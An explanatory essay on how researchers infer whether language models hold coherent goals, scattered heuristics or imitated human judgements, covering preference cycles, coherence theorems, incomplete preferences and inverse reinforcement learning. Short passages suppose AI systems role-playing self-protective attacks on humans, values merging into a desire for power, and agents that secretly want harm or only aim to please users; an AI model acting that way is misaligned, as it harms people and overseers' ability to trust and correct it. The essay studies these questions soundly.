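# Inferring what kind of values a language model has from its inconsistencies

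## Three accounts of a model's values and what each predicts

Researchers try to work out what a language model values, if it values anything, by collecting thousands of its answers to questions such as which patient to treat first, which of two policies is better, or whose life to save. The answers often contradict one another. These contradictions are worth studying as evidence of whether the model pursues one fixed goal, follows scattered habits, or repeats what people tend to write, because the first kind of system calls for different precautions from the other two.

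In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested GPT-OSS 20B, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download. They gave it dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a large survey about whom a runaway car should hit, and asked which of two people to sacrifice. The model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the male executive rather than an old woman. If it were following a single order, it would also sacrifice the athlete rather than the old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman.

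Three accounts could explain this inconsistency. The model may have a firm ranking and have made a mistake on one pair. It may have no ranking of people, only separate habits triggered by the athlete's fitness, the woman's age and the executive's job. Or it may be repeating what humans say, and humans also disagree about such cases.

### How a model comes to give an answer

Developers first train a neural network, a program governed by billions of adjustable numbers, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous collection of text. They repeatedly adjust the numbers to improve its predictions. The trained network computes a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), which gives the probability of each token that could follow the text w₁ … wₙ. A model with only this training is called a base model. It will continue a text with more of the same kind,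 whether the text is a forum quarrel or a sermon.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. As Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe it in *The Persona Selection Model*, developers supply dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, then adjust the network to make helpful and accurate replies from the Assistant more probable and harmful ones less probable. Some of this training gives the network example replies to copy, and some uses reinforcement learning, in which the network generates replies and training strengthens those that score well.

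The software writes a reply by drawing one token at random according to the network's probabilities, adding it to the text, and drawing again, so the same question can get different answers. If the network gives "A" a probability of 0.7 and "B" 0.3, about seven runs in ten will answer A. Researchers therefore ask each question many times, or read the probabilities directly, as Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) did with five widely used models in *Do large language models rank moral values?*

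### Preferences, rankings and numbers

Most of this research relies on the forced choice, a question that makes the model pick one of two options. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues used outcomes such as "You receive $5,000" and "You receive a ceramic coffee mug", told the model to reply only with A or B, and asked about each pair twenty times, ten in each order. In this setting, a preference for x over y is a tendency to pick x when y is the alternative. This is called a revealed preference because the researcher infers it from choices, whereas a stated preference is one the chooser reports.

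A set of preferences amounts to a ranking if it is transitive and complete. Transitivity means that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A violation is a cycle, like the one among the athlete, the executive and the old woman. Completeness means that, for any two options, the chooser either prefers one or values them exactly equally, rather than finding them incomparable. Forced choices detect incompleteness poorly because the model must answer even when it has no ranking. Mazeika and colleagues use decisiveness as a stand-in for completeness, checking how lopsided the answers stay when the order of the options changes.

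When preferences over a finite list of options are complete and transitive, a utility function can represent them. It assigns each option a number so that U(x) > U(y) exactly when the chooser prefers x to y. Only the order of the numbers matters. No utility function fits GPT-OSS 20B's three answers, because it would have to satisfy U(athlete) > U(executive) > U(old woman) > U(athlete), which would make U(athlete) greater than itself.

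Random answers often avoid a cycle among three options. There are eight ways to answer the three pairwise questions. Six match a ranking and two are cycles, so a program that flipped a coin for each answer would look transitive three times out of four. With hundreds of options, the same program would almost certainly produce a cycle.

Since sampled answers vary, researchers usually allow for noise. In a random utility model, each option has a score plus a random disturbance, and the option with the higher total wins. Single answers can form a cycle by chance. But if the disturbances are independent and symmetric around zero, the option with the higher score wins more than half the time in every pair, so majority answers over many runs cannot form a cycle.

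### Where the accounts come from

On the coherent-goal account, one stable ranking of outcomes guides the model's choices across contexts, and the contradictions are noise. Mazeika and colleagues are its main empirical advocates. They fitted a utility function to each of 23 models, found that it predicted choices better in larger models, and concluded that the models' values go beyond "simply parroting training biases". The ranking need not be simple or harmful, and one that put human welfare first would count. But it must hold when the subject or the wording changes, which is a stricter requirement than giving transitive answers to one list of questions. Wasson and colleagues similarly argue that transitivity is necessary but not sufficient for weighing moral values, because a process with no moral content could also produce an orderly ranking.

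The best-known source of the bundle-of-heuristics account is shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, initially as a theory of people. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoc, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The brain's reward circuitry responds by strengthening the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke, and those thoughts come more readily the next time a friend is around. A "shard" is an influence on decisions that formed this way and becomes active in certain contexts. *Shard Theory*, a community reference page, extends the definition to artificial networks, where training reinforces whichever circuits earned reward and similar inputs trigger them again later. AXRP (2023), an interview with Pope on a podcast about AI safety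 research, contrasts "ruthless coherent utility optimization" with "a mishmash of contextually activated desires".

The forum post *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* lists nine theses of shard theory, including that agentic shards will seize power and that the order of training events strongly shapes the final values. The bundle-of-heuristics account requires only the first thesis, that contextually activated influences make up the agent, and adds that no common ranking underlies them.

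*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) shows how such an influence appears in behavior. It examined a network that sometimes went to a piece of cheese in a maze and sometimes to the top-right corner, where the cheese had been during training. Over 5,000 mazes, a statistical model using features of the maze predicted the destination 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". If the network had chosen between the two at random, those features would not have helped predict its choice. They still leave much of the choice unexplained, and a maze-solver is very different from a language model, but this is the right kind of evidence because it shows that context helps predict which aim the network pursues.

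One account is that the model imitates human judgement, reproducing the moral responses in its training text along with their biases and disagreements. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives an influential description of how this works, in which a chatbot role-plays by keeping many possible characters in play, all consistent with the conversation so far. In a game of twenty questions, for example, a chatbot is asked to think of an object, answers yes or no for a while, and then names the object. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits the earlier answers, because it never settled on one. Values could work the same way, with each new run drawing a somewhat different character.

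Shanahan and colleagues focused mainly on base models. Marks and colleagues extend the idea to assistants. In their account, pre-training teaches the network to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Under the imitation account, a model that simulates many characters should be inconsistent, but one that simulates a single well-defined character might be as consistent as any agent with a goal.

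### Six tests

A model with a coherent goal may show a few cycles by chance, but they should vanish from its majority answers when researchers repeat the same questions. A bundle of heuristics produces cycles that last. In the opening example, a rule that protects the frail could decide between the executive and the old woman, a rule that favours whoever has more years left could decide between the old woman and the athlete, and a rule that favours responsible jobs could decide between the two men. Imitation also produces lasting cycles, through Condorcet's voting paradox. Suppose a third of writers would sacrifice the three in the order athlete, executive, old woman; another third in the order executive, old woman, athlete; and the rest in the order old woman, athlete, executive. Every writer is consistent, yet two thirds would sacrifice the athlete before the executive, two thirds the executive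 before the old woman, and two thirds the old woman before the athlete. A model that gave each answer as often as these writers do would show the cycle however many times researchers repeated the questions.

The repetition has to stay within one version of the questions. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over twelve sets of dilemmas, four of the five models showed a tidy moral ranking that matched none of the individual sets.

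Improving an option tests a model's consistency without relying on luck to find a cycle. If a model prefers A to B, and A+ is A with more of what makes it good, then the model should also prefer A+ to B. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) uses this test to check Mazeika and colleagues' claim. A model that follows local rules can fail the test because an improvement may introduce a new cue. For example, it might take $5,000 over the coffee mug but turn down $5 million because so large a sum triggers a habit of appearing modest. A model that imitates people should fail mainly where people do.

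Rewording works on the same principle but holds the outcomes fixed. A ranking of outcomes should stay the same when only the phrasing or the order of the options changes, but rules that respond to cues in the text can give different answers, and so can people. When Wasson and colleagues reversed which of two moral wrongs came first, 26 of 30 comparisons gave a different ranking or a different set of cycles. In eight of the 30, the more probable answers formed a ranking under one order and contained cycles under the other. This is evidence against a coherent goal, at least in models answering without step-by-step reasoning, as these were. It does little to distinguish the other two accounts, because human choosers show such reversals too, as the same researchers note.

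Comparing the model's errors with human errors is meant to help distinguish the three accounts. If the model imitates people, it should make the same mistakes they do, in the same direction and on the same cases, and the base model should already make them. If it follows heuristics learned in post-training, some of those heuristics should have no human counterpart. If it pursues a coherent goal, there is no reason to expect human mistakes in particular.

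Asking a model the same question many times shows how much its answers vary. If the model has a coherent goal, its answers should be nearly unanimous except when two options are close in value. If it has a bundle of rules, its answers should also be steady as long as the wording doesn't change, but should waver when two rules conflict. If it imitates a population, a question that splits people 60 to 40 should split its answers about the same way. Two findings count against that last prediction for finished assistants. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that advanced models do not reflect the diversity of human values. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), which used 116 moral vignettes from an American survey, found that each provider's larger models are further from the human baseline than its smaller ones. Both results are consistent with the model imitating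 one particular kind of person.

The three accounts also predict different actions. A model with a coherent goal should bring about the outcomes it ranks highly when it gets the chance, even if no one has asked it a question. A model whose values are a bundle should do this only where the situation contains the familiar cues. An imitator should act as its character would, and characters can be hypocrites or villains. Shanahan and colleagues point out that science fiction is full of AI systems that attack humans to protect themselves, so a suitable prompt can lead a chatbot to play one, and if it has access to email, the consequences are real whatever the motive.

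| Test | Coherent goal | Bundle of heuristics | Imitation of human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycles | Rare; gone from majority answers | Lasting, where different pairs trigger different rules | Lasting where people disagree; rare if the model plays one steady character |
| Improved options | A winning option keeps winning | Reversals where the improvement adds a new cue | Reversals mainly where people make them |
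| Reworded questions | Same answer | Answer follows the cues in the wording | Answer shifts where wording sways people or suggests another speaker |
| Comparison with human errors | No particular match | Partial match, plus errors peculiar to the training | Same errors, same direction, present in the base model |
| Repeated attempts | Near-unanimous unless options are close in value | Steady under one wording; split where rules compete | Split as people split, or narrow for a single character |
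| Opportunities to act | Pursues high-ranked outcomes in every setting | Acts on a preference only where its cues appear | Acts as the character would |

### Overlaps and mixtures

A coherent goal and the imitation of one consistent character are the hardest pair to tell apart. Both predict few cycles, stable answers and conduct that matches those answers, so a model could pass every test in the coherent-goal column while portraying a person with firm principles. Bundles and imitation also predict similar cycles and sensitivity to wording. Even a close match with human errors does not quite separate these two, because shard theorists hold that people acquire their values through a similar kind of learning, which might produce similar quirks without any copying. Mistakes that people do not make are probably more informative, though a lack of skill can also cause them.

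The accounts are hard to separate partly because imitation concerns where a model's values came from, while a coherent goal concerns how they fit together. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that larger models' utility functions resemble each other because their training text overlaps. If they are right, a coherent ranking is partly imitation. The mix of the three can also vary by subject. The same model might rank sums of money consistently, follow a fixed rule about anything to do with weapons, and answer questions about runaway cars much as survey respondents do.

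Marks and colleagues report a case where a model's habit seems to conflict with its character. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its reasoning, answered "No", and then corrected itself. They attribute the "No" to a strong bias in yes/no questions about simple arithmetic, and their best guess is that the network was trying to portray a knowledgeable assistant from contradictory stage directions. A reader who favoured the bundle account could explain the "No" by the bias alone, without assuming that the network was trying to portray anyone.

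Another of their experiments doesn't clearly support one account over the others. They wrote a user's message saying that the assistant would work out a probability with two dice if a coin landed heads, and write a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue the user's text rather than reply as the assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across fifty variants it favoured whichever result led to the task it preferred, while its base model stayed near even odds. The preference therefore came from post-training, and it affects text outside the Assistant's turns. A coherent goal would explain that, and so would a character whose preferences carry over into the rest of the text. But a learned habit of steering away from harmful material would also produce "heads" in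 the poisoned-water example.

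## What coherence arguments say about a system with one goal

The six tests depend on the assumption that a system with one goal would choose consistently. The usual defence is a coherence argument, meant to show that an agent with inconsistent preferences will needlessly give up things it values. If the argument works, contradictions are evidence that a system lacks a single goal, and a capable system should have few of them. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how much of the argument works.

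### The axioms

The argument starts from lotteries, because real choices rarely have certain outcomes. A lottery gives each of several outcomes a probability, such as a 45% chance of $5 million and a 55% chance of nothing. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set four conditions on an agent's preferences between lotteries. Two are completeness and transitivity, with transitivity covering ties as well: an agent that prefers X to Y and finds Y exactly as good as Z must prefer X to Z. The other two concern probabilities:

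- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to pY + (1 − p)Z, for any third lottery Z and any probability p between 0 and 1. The chance of getting Z instead makes no difference.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse.

They proved that an agent meets all four exactly when there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery with outcomes x₁ … xₙ and probabilities p₁ … pₙ is p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

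The utilities come from the agent's choices. The worst outcome has a utility of 0 and the best has a utility of 1. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and taking a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. With lotteries, the relative distances between utilities matter as well as their order. The scale is still arbitrary, since doubling every utility or adding a million to each would not change any choice.

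This theorem shows how to describe an agent that meets the axioms. It is not about losing money or making mistakes, and anyone who expects an AI system to meet the axioms needs a further argument.

### From avoiding losses to maximising utility

The best-known further argument is the money pump. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, illustrates it in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) with a diner who prefers pineapple pizza to mushroom, onion to pineapple, and mushroom to onion. The diner starts with a slice of mushroom pizza and a dollar, and will pay a cent to swap a slice for one they prefer. They pay for pineapple, then onion, then mushroom, which leaves them with the original slice and 97 cents. After 33 rounds, the diner has one cent left.

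A strategy is dominated if another available strategy does better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The diner's strategy was dominated because refusing every swap would have left the diner with the same pizza and more money. Any strict ranking of the three toppings would have prevented the loss, so the argument gives no reason to choose one ranking over another.

Yudkowsky uses an example about trading fruit to get from rankings to quantities. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, three fewer apples than she started with, because she gave four apples for each orange and got back only two or three. If she had picked one exchange rate and refused any trade that was worse, she could not have lost apples without gaining oranges. Once every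 good has a consistent exchange rate with apples, those rates work as utilities.

For choices that involve risk, coherence arguments also use the Independence axiom. In one version of the Allais paradox, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If u($0) = 0, the first preference requires u($1m) > 0.9u($5m). The second requires 0.5u($1m) < 0.45u($5m), which means u($1m) < 0.9u($5m), so no utility function fits both.

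The second pair of gambles is a 50% chance of facing the first pair, and a trader can exploit that. A switch is set to the $1 million option, and a coin toss will decide whether the player gets to play at all. Before the toss, the player pays a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the toss allows play, the player now prefers the certain million and pays another penny to move the switch back. The player would have saved money by leaving the switch alone, however the coin landed. The trick depends on the player not foreseeing the second payment, because a player who did could refuse to make the first.

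The conclusion is that an agent that avoids dominated strategies acts as if it were maximising expected utility, though it need not think in those terms. For example, a hospital administrator who saves as many lives as possible on a fixed budget will roughly fund everything below some cost per life and nothing above it, even if they find pricing a life repugnant. Yudkowsky admits that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, and calls these demonstrations "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist". He points to Abraham Wald's complete class theorem for the rigorous case.

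### Whether the theorems prove it

Arbital's reference page *Coherence theorems* makes a strong version of the general claim, that an agent whose behavior fits no consistent ordering "must be executing dominated strategies". In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that none of the theorems people cite for this claim proves it. Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor Leonard Savage's, which also derives the agent's probabilities from its choices, mentions dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, in which a bettor with inconsistent probabilities accepts a set of bets that must lose, restrict beliefs but not preferences. Wald's theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

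The remaining arguments are money pumps, which are weakest as arguments for completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still has none when a dollar is added to the egg. It might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone. It would have lost a dollar, but its preferences didn't require either swap, whereas the diner preferred the new slice every time. Thornley's agent can protect itself by never taking anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up the egg with the dollar, it refuses to swap the album for the egg alone. It never preferred the egg to the album, so it passes up nothing it prefers by refusing.

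*Absolutist AI* (2023), which considers AI systems with absolute prohibitions, similarly concludes in a footnote that one can show at most that agents with incomplete preferences may pursue dominated strategies. It adds that money-pump arguments for the other axioms assume completeness. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) credits the philosopher Johan Gustafsson with the fullest version of the opposing case, which argues for completeness first and then derives the other axioms from it.

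One reply from critics is that a trader can push the agent through the gaps in its preferences in whichever direction makes money, since the agent has no preference against the swap. This fails if the agent remembers what it gave up. Another reply is that Thornley's defence assumes the agent knows in advance which trades it will face, and real agents don't. John Wentworth and David Lorell argued more generally that incomplete preferences lead to strictly dominated strategies. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, disputes this with a formal choice rule. The agent compares whole plans, keeps those that no other plan beats, and among these avoids any that an earlier option beat. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule avoids sure losses and missed sure gains, even under uncertainty, provided its preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference in it.

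A subtler worry is that an agent that remembers its past refusals will gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete. Petersen answers with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare hay with water. Once it starts towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay. Petersen also proves that, for agents that meet options they had never considered, some sets of options always stay unranked. A critic replies that the rule just moves the arbitrary commitment to the start. I think this disagreement is hard to settle for an observer who sees only the choices, but the simplest result holds either way. An agent with a cycle of strict preferences can lose money forever if it acts on each of them as the offers come.

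### Gaps, cycles and the improved option

Doubts about completeness are much older than AI. The economist Robert Aumann called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, and *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) starts from this remark. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reports the common defence of completeness, that "people, in the end, make choices", and also reports that Savage had trouble telling indifference from incompleteness. Someone who takes the egg one day and the album the next could be indifferent between them or have incomplete preferences.

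Improving one option slightly can distinguish indifference from what Thornley calls a preferential gap, where the chooser has no ranking of the two options. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills will prefer either pot once it gains an eleventh. This follows from transitivity. If A and B are equally good and A+ is better than A, then A+ is better than B. With a preferential gap, a small improvement can leave both A and A+ unranked against B. A cycle differs from both cases because the chooser prefers one option in every pair.

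| State of the chooser | A against B | A+ against A | A+ against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | No preference | Prefers A+ | Prefers A+ |
| Gap | No preference | Prefers A+ | No preference |
| Cycle | Prefers A | Prefers A+ | Prefers B |

Forcing a model to choose can hide the difference between the last two rows. If a model with a gap flips a coin whenever it has no preference, then one time in four it will pick A over B and B over A+, which looks like a cycle. The other three times, its answers will fit a ranking. If it habitually picks B when it can't decide, it will appear to firmly rank B above A+ and A+ above A.

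Asking many times helps with the coin-flipper. If it chooses A and B equally often, a random utility model with independent and identically distributed noise gives them equal scores, so A+ should beat B as often as it beats A. If A+ beats A nineteen times in twenty but beats B only half the time, that model is wrong. A gap would explain the result, but so would a complete ranking with noise that is correlated between similar options. A and A+ share most of their features, so the same disturbance may affect both and cancel out, making them easier to compare with each other than with B. In that case, even a small improvement to A should shift the choices between A+ and B slightly towards A+, whereas a gap should leave them evenly split until the improvement is large. Improving A in steps can therefore do more to distinguish the two explanations than a single improvement.

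In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) apply the same point to people who compare pairs of AI answers to produce training data. They prove that a person forced to choose between incomparable answers will look irrational, because the choice may reverse on another day. The training data may therefore record a gap in human values as an error. Choice data can sometimes expose such gaps. In *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025) give each alternative an upper and a lower utility, and show that with a suitable outside variable researchers can reject the hypothesis that everyone's preferences are complete. They apply their methods to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio.

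Gaps in a model's preferences also weaken the rewording test. *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects* (2022) argues that the rule that descriptions shouldn't change a choice assumes complete preferences. If a model can't rank two moral wrongs, letting the order of the options decide is no worse than flipping a coin. This could explain some of the reversals that Wasson and colleagues found, but it wouldn't explain a reversal between A+ and A, which the model can rank.

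### Any behavior maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that even if the argument succeeds, we can't use it to predict anything. For any agent, let h be everything that has happened so far and let a be an action. Define U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The agent maximises U perfectly. Even a robot that lies on the floor and twitches at random maximises its own U, though nobody would say that it was pursuing a goal.

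The pizza cycle disappears in the same way if the diner wanted precisely that sequence of slices and payments. GPT-OSS 20B's three answers about the athlete, the executive and the old woman also stop being a cycle if "sacrificing the athlete when the alternative is the executive" is a different outcome from "sacrificing the athlete when the alternative is the old woman". A researcher who finds a cycle has already decided that the two outcomes are the same. That decision is reasonable if the question is whether the model ranks people, but it doesn't follow from any theorem.

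Defenders of coherence arguments reply that training rules out such strange utility functions. A system that earns reward for later results will lose reward by running in circles, so training will weaken whatever made it do so. Shah accepts that there may be good reasons of this kind to expect goal-directed AI, but he argues that they are claims about how people build these systems, which the mathematics of expected utility does not establish.

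### Pressure towards coherence

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, answers that an argument can change what is likely without ruling anything out. She also distinguishes behavior from what produces it. Her example is an assistant that buys its user a $5-a-week gym membership, upgrades to a $7 one that adds morning classes, and then saves $1 by accepting evenings only, which leaves the user paying $6 a week without the morning classes. An observer could invent a utility function that favors this exact sequence. But if the assistant actually wants the user to have a good membership and more money, and weighs the two differently from one offer to the next, it has a reason to change.

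Grace describes three ways the change could happen: the agent corrects itself, its makers or its training correct it, or more coherent rivals outcompete it. She expects the result to resemble the original agent, with less internal conflict. An agent that wavers between trading ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on about twelve, and is unlikely to develop an unrelated desire, such as to ride dolphins. She concedes that nobody knows how strong the pressure is. Humans still fail the Allais test after hundreds of thousands of years, and a system with nothing like preferences may be under no such pressure.

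The first route seems weak for a language model that answers survey questions in separate conversations, because it keeps no record of its earlier answers and faces no penalty for contradicting them. Training could still affect its consistency. If Grace is right, models should be most consistent about things like money and time in tasks where waste lowers their reward, and less consistent about runaway cars. That pattern would fit a mixture of the three accounts better than any one of them.

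In *Value systematization*, AI researcher Richard Ngo describes another way scattered values can become orderly. An agent learns to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. His clearest human example is utilitarianism, which starts from ordinary moral intuitions and replaces many of them with a concern for total welfare. A preference for simplicity favours this change, and attachment to existing values, which he calls conservatism, resists it. In a neural network, the preference for simplicity might come from training's known tendency to favour simple solutions, and the conservatism might come from the small steps by which training adjusts the network.

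Ngo's process can happen without a money pump, and it can change what the agent wants, whereas Grace expects a tidier version of the same preferences. Ngo worries that curiosity, a liking for new tools and a habit of stockpiling resources could merge into a desire for power over the world. Values such as human morality and cooperation with other AI systems could also merge into general benevolence. He thinks values could narrow too, so that a system that values resources in general, and then trains only where money is available, may end up valuing just money. He also thinks AI systems may systematise less than people do, because tighter limits on brain size and data give people more need for simplicity. His account is a conjecture about training, and he reports no measurements of a model going through this process. Researchers could look for it by running the same preference tests on successive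 versions of a model during training and checking whether a common ranking replaces separate rules.

### What an observed violation rules out

If a model's majority answers form a cycle under one fixed wording, then no single ranking of those outcomes, as the researcher described them, produced the answers. This counts against a coherent goal that covers those outcomes, but it doesn't exclude a coherent goal about something else. A model whose only aim was to give each user the answer that user would like best could contradict itself about which patient to save, because its goal doesn't rank patients. A cycle in one domain also doesn't rule out a firm ranking in another, or show that the cycle will persist after further training.

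If a model splits evenly between two options and still does so after one is slightly improved, that counts only against a complete ranking. The model could still have a partial ranking, and an agent with one can pursue what it values and refuse sure losses. Decision theorists often represent such an agent with a set of utility functions, where the agent prefers one option to another only if every function ranks it higher. A bundle of heuristics in which any rule could block a choice might behave the same way, so this pattern alone can't show whether a model has a partial ranking or a bundle of heuristics.

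We can't tell from either kind of violation whether a model is using heuristics or imitating people. A model with the Allais pattern may have learned a rule that favours certainty, or it may be copying people who follow one. A model that shows no violations may still be inconsistent, since, as Yudkowsky points out, humans may be unable to spot the inconsistencies of a much more capable system.

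## Why the same choices can fit different values

A model's choices depend both on what it values and on how well it acts on those values. An observer sees only the choices, so even a complete record of them would not be enough to determine what the model values. Similarly, a person who takes the worse of two jobs may have wanted that job, or may have wanted what the other one offered but misjudged it.

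### Rewards and planners

Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer what an agent wants from what it does. Most assume that the agent acts optimally apart from random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that assumption. They describe an agent by two unknowns, a reward function and a planner. The reward function R assigns a number to each action in each situation. The planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy, which specifies what the agent does in every situation. The planner includes all of the agent's skill and biases. A pair (p, R) fits an observed policy π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann had humans in mind, but the mathematics applies to any agent.

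Suppose a language model, in three forced choices, picks curing a patient over getting a coffee mug, the mug over getting nothing, and the cure over nothing. Let R be 2 for the cure, 1 for the mug and 0 for nothing. At least three pairs fit these choices.

| Question | Model's choice | Maximiser with reward R | Minimiser with reward −R | List-follower with no reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cure or mug | Cure | 2 is higher than 1 | −2 is lower than −1 | Entry 1: cure |
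| Mug or nothing | Mug | 1 is higher than 0 | −1 is lower than 0 | Entry 2: mug |
| Cure or nothing | Cure | 2 is higher than 0 | −2 is lower than 0 | Entry 3: cure |

The maximiser likes curing people. The minimiser would rather they stayed ill, but always does the opposite of what it wants. The list-follower wants nothing. Asking more questions would not tell them apart, because the minimiser agrees with the maximiser on every possible question and the list can be made long enough to cover any set of questions.

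Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function fits every policy, because the planner that turns rewards into a policy could be one that returns the same policy whatever reward it receives. Watching the agent in more environments can't resolve this ambiguity, though it can resolve some others if the agent is optimal. The ambiguity can also do harm, unlike the arbitrary scale of a utility function. If an assistant tries to serve the agent it has observed, then whatever it does, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its regret, the shortfall from the best achievable result, at least half the maximum possible.

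Contradictory choices can also fit different values. In GPT-OSS 20B's cycle over whom to sacrifice, the order athlete, executive, old woman explains two of the three answers if the planner made a mistake on the third. The order executive, old woman, athlete also explains two, and so does old woman, athlete, executive. Under each order, a different answer is the mistake, and the cycle doesn't show which order is right.

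### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

The minimiser seems absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that trying to exclude it by preferring the simplest pair that fits would select the wrong pairs. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object.

Applying p to R gives the policy and takes very little extra code, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. The list-follower is hardly more complex than the policy, because it only adds an instruction to ignore rewards. Another simple pair combines a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else with a planner that picks the highest immediate reward. This is much like Shah's utility function that fits any behavior. Negating both the planner and the reward gives a third simple pair. All three are therefore close to the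 minimum complexity.

The pair we want has to contain more, because it must specify which choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. For example, people will pay more or less for goods after seeing an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable description of a human shopper would need to include the sizes of these effects. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox. Their subjects disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. We can't settle such disputes from the policy alone, so the intended pair needs extra information. Armstrong and Mindermann leave this as a conjecture, since nobody has a formal definition of a reasonable pair.

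Their other result doesn't depend on such a definition. If a planner p and reward R fit the model's behavior, so do −p and −R, where −p is the planner that treats every reward as its negative. The two pairs differ only by a couple of minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a model that wants to help from one that wants to harm but always does the opposite. Inventing a programming language in which the intended pair is one character long would avoid these problems only by building the answer into the language.

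A language model's weights are a program that turns questions into answers, and pairing that program with "no reward" fits the model's choices perfectly. So anyone who says the model has goals, or says it has none, is relying on premises besides its choices, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. People must share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

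### Modelling the bias first

One option is to assume that the agent has a particular bias. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. With k = 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the agent takes the $100. When both rewards are 30 days further away, they are worth about 3.2 and 3.4, so the agent plans to wait for the $110 but takes the $100 once it is available.

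Researchers simulated agents walking through a small town to find lunch. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop and goes in. She is a naive agent, because she did not foresee giving in. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, meaning she foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Both agents pick each action with a probability proportional to exp(α × expected utility), where α runs from 0 for random choice to infinity for perfect choice. The researchers then used Bayes' rule to infer utilities, beliefs, the discount rate k, α and the agent's type together.

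In one test, an agent ate at a donut shop twice and at the vegetarian cafe once. A model without the bias inferred that the agent preferred donuts and treated the cafe trip as noise. The model with the bias put the probability that the agent preferred the cafe at 0.59, because temptation could explain the donuts and one of the walks looked like Beth's detour. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% also thought the agent preferred the cafe. The margin of error was 7 points, so this is weak evidence that people reason as the model does. Stronger evidence comes from a separate experiment, in which 120 people rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation of the two walks, although they had already seen evidence that the agent liked the cafe.

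Before seeing any walks, Evans and colleagues had to choose the shape of the discount curve, the two types of agent and the range of possible utilities. They also never let α go below zero, which excludes the minimiser. If the agent has some other bias, their method will still return an answer, and it may be badly wrong. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student was too optimistic, but an observer who assumed hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing all night.

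Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias from data instead. They assumed that the agent plans in the same way across similar tasks, and trained a neural network to model that planning. This assumption isn't enough by itself, because an agent that always minimises its reward also plans in the same way everywhere. They therefore also assumed either that the agent is close to optimal or that the observer already knows what it wants in some of the tasks. Learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network was such an inaccurate planner that its errors did far more harm than the learning did good.

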